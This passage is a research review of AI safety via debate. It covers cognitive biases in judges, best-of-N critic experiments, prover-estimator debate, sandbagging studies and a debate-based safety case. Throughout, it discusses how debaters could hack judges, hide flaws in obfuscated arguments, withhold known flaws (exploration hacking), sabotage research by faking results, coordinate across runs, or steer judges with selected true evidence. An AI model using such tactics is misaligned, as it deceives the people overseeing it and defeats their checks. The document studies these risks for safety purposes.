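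Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read an AI-written debate about a detective story and say who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique, such as extra length, technical jargon, a logical fallacy or an argument built to anchor the reader's first impression, while the facts of the story stayed the same. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using the technique, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so their figure describes techniques selected because they worked, much as training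 selects them. However, the debaters in this study weren't trained, and the other side could check any false claim about the story against the text.

### Whether the critic has to train

Debate training spends compute on an opponent that learns alongside the solver, and it is unclear how much that learning adds. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies AI oversight, examined this without training any model. It used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the researchers keep the one a judge scores highest. Keeping the best of ten answers roughly imitates training against that judge, with less compute.

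The method works like this for a debate with one round of criticism:

1. The model writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. For each solution, it writes 50 criticisms.
3. The judge gives a probability that the solution is right after reading each criticism.
4. A "trained" critic picks the criticism that lowers the judge's estimate most, out of ten drawn at random.
5. A "trained" solver picks the solution that keeps the highest estimate under that criticism, again out of ten.
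6. The researchers check how often the chosen solution is actually correct.

Suppose the judge alone gives one solution a score of 0.9 and another 0.7, but after good criticism the scores drop to 0.2 and 0.6. The solver picks the first solution when the judge works alone and the second when there is a critic.

The main experiments used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and a weaker open model as the judge. The 28 problems came from programming contests, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. The researchers repeated the experiments with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. With rebuttals, one problem took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost around $500.

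On the programming problems, when solutions were chosen by the judge's score alone, the solver won more often but was right less often. Adding a round of criticism removed this judge hacking. A further round, in which the solver answered the criticism, raised accuracy again on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better than any debate.

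Picking the strongest criticism instead of a random one made no measurable difference overall. The estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. A follow-up in the comments found that averaging the judge's estimate over many criticisms helped a lot, while looking for the most damaging one mostly didn't help.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind runs, where preliminary debates against a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob must train alongside Alice. Part of the explanation may be that best-of-N only selects from outputs the model already produces, while over thousands of training steps Alice can develop a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a frozen critic can't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect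 such habits.

The same limit applies to obfuscation. If a model would write an obfuscated argument once in a million attempts, a sample of 50 will almost certainly not contain one, no matter how well such an argument would do against the critic.

A third study, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), also did no training. It paired strong debaters with weaker judges from the same family, for example Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, on programming, logic and mathematics. In five of the eight combinations of models and subjects, judges who saw a debate had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong solutions) roughly 6 to 14 percentage points higher than judges who heard only from the solver. Nearly all the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Rebuttals added little, and the weakest judges didn't benefit from debate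 because they summarised the arguments without checking them.

The critic in this study was free to agree with the solver. A commenter objected that this was a grader with extra help, not an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that the format was not adversarial. Their judges also tended to follow the critic. In one pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Such deference works while the critic tries to be accurate, but the July runs show what can happen to a deferential judge once the critic trains to win.

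### Knowing that an answer is wrong

A few results from 2026 are relevant to the difference between knowing a conclusion is false and being able to show where the argument fails, although none of the studies was designed to measure it.

Arcadia Alignment published two of its programming debates. In one, the problem was about a random walk on a network with $N$ arms, each $M$ steps long, starting from the centre. The program had to compute how many steps the walk takes on average to visit every point. The solver had guessed the formula

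$$NM(NM + N - 1),$$

which gives the right answer, 20, for the example in the problem. Both of the published criticisms tried two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6. The weaker criticism also arrived at 6 and called the match accidental, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The stronger one said that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

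The true answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first end and one to come back. From there it needs three more on average, because half the time it spends two steps going to the end it has already visited and returning. The formula fails on this input, so the critic found a real counterexample, but it miscalculated the correct value and the judge believed it anyway. If the experiment had recorded only the verdict, the critic would seem to have understood the error.

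In the other debate, even the strongest criticism did not include a successful counterexample. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine that could process a given number of items. It used a search method that works only if the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises, but the cost here moves up and down in steps. The critic pointed this out and tried twice to construct an input on which the program would fail, but neither attempt showed a failure. In the second attempt, the critic also got two of the four costs wrong.

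This is the closest any of these experiments came to a flaw that nobody could locate. The critic was confident that the program was wrong but couldn't demonstrate it. However, it had identified the faulty part and lacked only a failing example, which isn't hard to find with more computation. In one such example, one kind of machine processes five items for 4 yen, another processes one item for 1 yen, and the budget is 13 yen. Three machines of the first kind and one of the second process 16 items for exactly 13 yen. The program's search compares 5 and 11 machines of the second kind, finds 11 cheaper, and discards every option with fewer than 5, including the best one. It therefore calculates that 16 items cost 14 yen and reports too low a capacity.

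A critic that could run the program on small inputs would probably have found such a case quickly. Since extra time would probably have let the other side find the flaw, this is at most a weak example of obfuscation. The solver had also made an ordinary programming mistake rather than building the argument to resist inspection.

The experiment made the critic's task harder in two other ways. To save money, the researchers gave the debaters no private space for reasoning, so a critic had to search for the flaw in front of the judge. It often raised and withdrew several supposed errors before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. The instructions also forbade the critic to hedge or concede. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly instructed its debaters not to concede. Under such rules, an honest critic that cannot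 find the flaw in an obfuscated argument has to invent one, and its transcript will look like judge hacking.

In a side experiment in the DeepMind paper, Kenton and colleagues froze a set of Alice's solutions and trained Bob on them with the known answers. Bob learned to judge accurately whether each solution was right when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the true verdict. This suggests that Bob could learn to recognise a wrong answer more easily than to persuade the judge that it was wrong.

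We would expect that gap if Bob knew that solutions were wrong but couldn't find the errors, but it has other possible causes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. In half of the task, Bob also had to defend correct solutions, where there was no flaw to find. They didn't record whether Bob named the right step, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations. Counting how often his criticism identified the first false line would have come much closer to testing for obfuscation.

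Finding the flaw also mattered less in these runs than in theory, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. A solution can contain a false step and still end with the right number. Even after Bob exposed an error, the judge might therefore have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming that one step is wrong.

The preprint of the weak-judge study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), recommends rewarding critics for objections that someone can check, such as a small counterexample, instead of for disagreeing in general. It warns that a false trace of a program can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run the code. Rewarding checkable objections would discourage the July critic's empty accusations, but it wouldn't help a critic that correctly judges an argument to be wrong and has no checkable objection.

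### Training with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate is meant for a critic like that. Guan and Hou were the first to report training language models with it. Their prover, Alice, and estimator, Bob, debated answers to questions about long stories, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The debaters were Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

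Bob hardly learned anything. His accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%, and in a published transcript from the three-billion-parameter version, his probabilities were close to 50% at every level even though he could read the story. Measurements showed that Alice also remained almost identical to the model she started from, and her average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

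Alice could have exploited such an estimator by disputing his figure for any subclaim she knew to be true. She never learned to do this, which suggests that the training signal was too weak for her to learn much, let alone how to hide a flaw.

Guan and Hou go further, arguing that the protocol's incentives don't turn into behaviour that ordinary training can reach, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because a model that can't split a claim sensibly would fail under any protocol that depends on splitting. They also list small models, limited computing power and shallow argument trees among the likely causes. Their run with an eight-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 rounds of training.

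Their setup should also have helped Bob, because he trained directly on verdicts from the larger models about his subclaims, while the theory gives him only the payoffs of the game. Nobody could supply such verdicts for a truly obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou state that they did not build a benchmark with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their result suggests that the protocol is hard to train, but it does not show whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments in practice.

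### When a debater doesn't try

A critic may also miss a flaw because it isn't trying to find one. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied whether debate training would remove this kind of behaviour. They built small models that underperformed on questions about one topic and behaved normally on others, then trained them further.

In one experiment, a critic started with a habit of accepting false claims about a chosen topic. Training removed this habit slowly, even when the judge penalised it every time, and more slowly still with weaker judges. In another, two debaters trained against each other on multiple-choice questions while instructed to do badly on a chosen topic. They recovered more slowly on that topic than on the others, and longer debates widened the gap.

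The debaters weren't good at deceiving the judge, which tended to penalise them for trying. The main cause seems to be that what they learned on other topics no longer carried over to the chosen one. When the researchers weighted both kinds of question equally in training, the models improved on both at the same rate. Brown and colleagues caution that they used small models and simple questions, and don't fully understand the effect.

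A capable critic could have found any flaw in these debates. In the first experiment, the researchers kept only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly. The study matters for obfuscation because a judge can't tell a critic that holds back from one that can't find the flaw. Any test that counts missed flaws would have to check that the critic was searching for them, for instance by asking it about the same argument outside the debate and rewarding it only for naming the false step.

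### Why the existing experiments would miss it

None of these studies meets the third condition, and none systematically measures the fourth. The format of the 2026 experiments also makes obfuscation unlikely, because in the mathematics and programming debates Alice writes out her whole solution and Bob can read all of it. This format is closer to doubly-efficient debate than to the recursive debate in which the problem arose.

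Obfuscation could still enter through the steps that Alice skips. She might write that a certain case is impossible when neither she nor Bob could prove or disprove it in the time they have. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge found this convincing. This is a good defence for short competition problems, because an honest Alice can fill in the gap in her first answer, but it wouldn't work for arguments too long to write out in full.

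Alice also has little reason to defend a false answer when she can find the right one. In another DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed her to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes said so in her solution. As training continued, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, presumably because that made winning easier. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test, since a dishonest habit learned in training might be harder to remove than one that came from a prompt. A test of obfuscation therefore needs either a debater that must defend the false side throughout, as the dishonest debaters at OpenAI did, or questions on which a false answer is easier to support than the true one.

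Before running such a test, Guan and Hou would make sure that the judges of the final claims are reliable, then teach the prover to split claims coherently and the estimator to give accurate probabilities. They would wait until training was stable to try deep argument trees with hidden flaws, in which some branches take much more work to check than others. Arcadia Alignment also plans to study protocols that reward splitting a problem into simpler claims, and to move to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Both changes would bring its experiments closer to the conditions under which the OpenAI team ran into the obfuscated arguments problem.

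## Whether adversarial oversight survives the problem

Without such a test, researchers who disagree about the problem's severity are largely disagreeing about how much debate has to achieve.

### Learning everything a model knows

Barnes and Christiano worried about an AI that recommends a plan while knowing that the plan will have consequences people wouldn't accept. If people could learn everything the model knew, they would foresee those consequences and could train it not to propose such plans. So they required debate to reward the right answer whenever a model can efficiently find it, and to do so with a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation.

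Obfuscated arguments keep debate from meeting this standard if, as Barnes and Christiano believe, many important decisions can't rest on arguments small or robust enough to check. Debate then couldn't reliably reward a model for warning people about a plan it knew was dangerous.

They call this a quantitative limitation, and how much it matters depends on the numbers. Suppose a model needs 1,000 steps of its own reasoning to see that a plan is dangerous, and the shortest argument a person could follow has 10,000 steps. Writing that argument takes ten times as much work as the model's own reasoning, which a developer might accept. If the argument has a trillion steps, it takes a billion times as much work, and no developer could pay for it.

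Barnes and Christiano don't show that honest debaters often lack a compact, stable argument on important decisions. They rely on the physics puzzles and the observation that experts are often rightly confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson. Evidence that honest debaters usually have such an argument would undercut Barnes and Christiano's position, and Pfau's proposed debates about textbook proofs could provide some. A way to trust what models learn from data, such as imitative generalisation, would make this limit on debate matter less without removing it.

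Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* set a similar standard. Under it, human feedback on an AI's output should be as good as if the human understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. DeepMind conceded that debate can't meet this standard if honest debaters can't efficiently counter bad-faith arguments. In April 2025 it nevertheless planned to devote most of its work on this kind of oversight to debate. The main alternative was to accept flawed feedback and try to make models generalise from it correctly, but DeepMind was more hopeful about improving the feedback.

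DeepMind chose debate partly because it has attractive theoretical properties, which researchers can study before superhuman systems exist. That reason is shaky, because obfuscated arguments break the early theorems once debaters have limited computing power. The plan makes sense if theorists can repair the protocols, and DeepMind lists obfuscated arguments among the problems they need to fix. A proof that every protocol must either reward some obfuscated arguments or reject most long true ones would remove much of the case for the plan. DeepMind also plans to monitor models in use and limit what they can access, in case training fails.

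### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out what a developer would have to show to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system they consider is a hypothetical AI researcher, used inside an AI company, that is better than people at its work but not vastly so. It runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The main danger they examine is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

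The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing how it plays.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. The developer can't compare the system's answers with the truth, or there would be no need for debate. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge every leaf. The developer then has to show that debate gives the same answers as this procedure, apart from small errors, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

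In the program with one faulty function out of 16, a full check would look at every function and find the fault. A recursive debate whose opponent has to guess which function is faulty would miss it 15 times out of 16, so the two procedures would usually disagree. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a proof that debate approximates the full check, whichever protocol the developer uses. Trial debates could show agreement only on problems small enough to check in full, and obfuscation gets worse as the tree grows.

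In May 2025, they expected prover-estimator debate to supply this proof. The corrected theorem of July 2026 supplies part of it, but it depends on stable arguments and doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium.

The full check can go wrong, because a judge who sees one leaf at a time can't notice a word changing meaning between leaves, as "displacement" did in the iceberg debate at OpenAI. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent check across branches. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine the two. They also worry that some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is worth pursuing, can't be defended step by step. Even a protocol immune to obfuscation wouldn't help with such knowledge, which is the kind Barnes and Christiano most wanted to reach.

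### Exploration and tolerable error

The first claim requires evidence that the debaters aren't passing up rewards on purpose. Training reinforces only what a model tries, so if a critic deliberately never mentions flaws it knows about, training can't reward it for pointing them out. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule it out, and call this a major gap.

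One proposed test is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Under recursive debate, however, an obfuscated argument would produce the same result, because more training can't help Bob find a flaw that is infeasible to find. If obfuscated arguments win, thorough exploration can even do harm by making the debaters more likely to discover them. Evidence about exploration is therefore not much use to the developer unless the debate rules reward the right answers.

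The fourth claim is a calculation. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, sabotage needs at least ten bad actions to succeed, and bad actions occur independently. If 0.1% of actions are bad, about one run in 9 million contains ten or more. If 1% are bad, 54% of runs do. This tenfold difference in the rate of bad actions decides whether the system is safe to use.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. At an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 runs contain about 1,000 bad actions, and a system could sabotage 100 of those runs by concentrating the bad actions in them. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a hostile system had chosen it. They rely on the resets to prevent coordination between runs, but note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

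Each finished paper would also go through several debates and be used only if it passes them all. This works well if each debate has a fair chance of finding a flaw. If the chance is 50%, a flawed paper survives ten independent debates about once in 1,000 times. If the flaw is so well hidden that each debate has a 0.1% chance of finding it, the paper survives all ten 99% of the time.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and that the fourth claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. Their second claim would fail for any protocol that still let well-trained debaters win with arguments that a full check would reject. Experimenters could look for such cases in trees of a few thousand leaves, which are small enough to check in full.

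AISI based its research agenda on the gaps in the sketch. It wants protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments without needing stability, and that let debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. The research areas that the institute's Alignment Project published in August 2025 include cognitive science, game theory and benchmark design as well as complexity theory.

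### Objections to the safety case

The forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* drew objections that would stand even if someone solved obfuscation. One commenter thought the sketch moved most of the difficulty into exploration. Suppose the AI knows a password that people could check but that training would never hit on by chance. To guarantee that the AI isn't withholding it, developers would need a way to make the AI reveal anything it knows that they can verify, which the commenter considered almost as hard as alignment itself. This problem differs from obfuscation because one debater knows the password and withholds it, whereas nobody knows where an obfuscated flaw is.

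The same commenter pointed out that developers might never know when to stop training, because debaters would probably keep getting better at winning and the tree of possible debates is far too large to explore. Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on explaining subtle truths to the judge when they could compete to manipulate the judge instead. The reply was that this was uncertain, but recursive debate should help, because a debater can lose on a single manipulative claim and can't hide it among many others.

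Wei Dai raised a different problem, that debaters might lead human judges to questions people have never thought about, where human judgement is unreliable and philosophers have made slow progress. Irving answered with an analogy to physics. Suppose people understand only Newton's theory, and the AI knows a better one that it can't get them to accept. Debaters may still be able to convince a judge that a question lies outside the range where Newton's theory has been tested. The system would then decline to answer, which would limit what it could do but not mislead anyone. Irving called this a capability cap.

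A similar cap could apply to long, fragile arguments. The cap works only if people can do without the missing answers. As Irving acknowledged, it fails if the better theory gives its users a decisive advantage over competitors.

### Debate as a better training signal

A less ambitious position is that debate only has to help a judge do better than they would alone. In his late 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a version in which many debates can end undecided. The judge picks a side confidently only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it. If one debater argued better but left questions open, the judge should stay at 50% confidence in each side. Bowman wanted the verdicts that judges did reach to be reliable, and thought a successful case would often be close to a proof.

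This is largely a defence against obfuscated arguments, since a judge who insists on checking the whole case won't accept one that nobody can check. But it also puts honest debaters at a disadvantage. Bowman said that his approach fails if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. He pointed out that the 2018 proposal had aimed at those questions, and that theorists still had problems to solve before anyone could use debate to answer them.

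An audience member asked what would happen if both AIs were confidently wrong. Bowman replied that the judge must check the evidence and the logic, without relying on the opponent to raise every objection. He expected such debates to be expensive and to serve as a last resort for checking safety or testing other methods.

Bowman's position depends on people learning to judge well, and the evidence he gave is mixed. In the experiment with New York University's competitive debaters, judges reached about 84% accuracy after months of practice, around ten points better than with a single consultant, and the transcripts were about a third shorter. But in 6 or 7% of cases they confidently chose the wrong answer. He suspected that careful judges could learn to avoid any particular fallacy if someone pointed it out often enough. He also said that "none of this works" if people have blind spots that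 training can't remove.

That experiment gave the debaters a text the judge couldn't read, which may explain much of the benefit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but helped little when the judge had the same information, and extra rounds then added nothing. Kenton and colleagues' later training run is better evidence for the practical position, because it used no hidden text and debate still did slightly better than training with the judge alone.

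Such a gain could reverse as training continues. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of a model's honest arguments and 90% of its false ones, so the model gains by being honest. If it then finds a kind of obfuscated argument that the judge accepts 97% of the time, it gains by using that kind wherever it can. An average improvement over direct judging early in training wouldn't rule out this reversal.

Defenders of the practical position can accept this if the method lasts long enough. One commenter on the safety case expected debate to still work when AI is intelligent enough to do useful research, and to break some time after that. Another doubted that much time would pass between AI becoming competent enough to help and becoming radically superhuman. The practical position would lose its appeal if debaters began to win with obfuscated arguments before they could do useful research.

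Some of the enthusiasm for debate has little to do with complexity theory. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, written a few weeks after Barnes and Christiano's post, Ngo (2021) was "reasonably compelled" by the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's claim that people evolved explicit reasoning mainly to win arguments. That would make a game of argument a natural way to teach a machine to reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that the claim seemed obviously false, because if reasoning had evolved only to sway other people, there would be no reason for persuasive arguments to help anyone build a spaceship. People who build spaceships can also test their arguments by trying to launch one, whereas the judge of an obfuscated argument may never get such a test.

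### Steering the judge with true statements

Debate could also give the right verdict and still influence people in ways they haven't agreed to. Holland and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied this in September 2026. Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the debater who argues this wins honestly. But it also tries to convince people that neglected maintenance caused the damage, by picking true evidence that points that way. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but leaves with an untested opinion about the maintenance crew.

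When a problem has several correct answers, the one a computation returns can reveal extra information. Suppose a program has to find any one of several marked entries in a long list, and a hidden fact determines whether three quarters of them are in the first half or the second. A program that searches at random returns a correct entry every time, but anyone who sees the entry can guess the hidden fact from which half it is in and be right 75% of the time.

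In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can do this deliberately by shifting the probabilities she states up or down, depending on the hidden fact. For the most robust procedures, with $K = 1$, Holland and colleagues' theorem allows shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, which change her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information she can convey grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift. With shifts that small, she would need several million steps to reveal a single yes-or-no fact, ignoring constant factors. That would be very long for a human debate, but perhaps not for an argument that only machines could write.

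Holland and colleagues partly address the problem by letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps as well as her error at one step. Over a window of 10,000 steps, he can catch constant shifts about six times smaller than the limit above, and she would need about 40 times as many steps to reveal the same fact. The judge must check the whole window, which uses up some of the effort debate was meant to save. The remedy also targets shifts that always go the same way, and they don't claim it keeps a transcript from revealing anything else.

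The result matters for the AISI safety case, which defines honesty as giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues had noted that their debates might miss a paper whose claims were true but subtly misleading, and had listed the step from honest answers to aligned behaviour as an open problem.

Holland and colleagues measure how much information a transcript contains, but they don't test whether a judge would notice it or be influenced by it. Their concern would be weaker if experiments found that people pick up almost nothing from such signals. The bridge example doesn't depend on subtle signals, though, since any human advocate can choose which true evidence to present.
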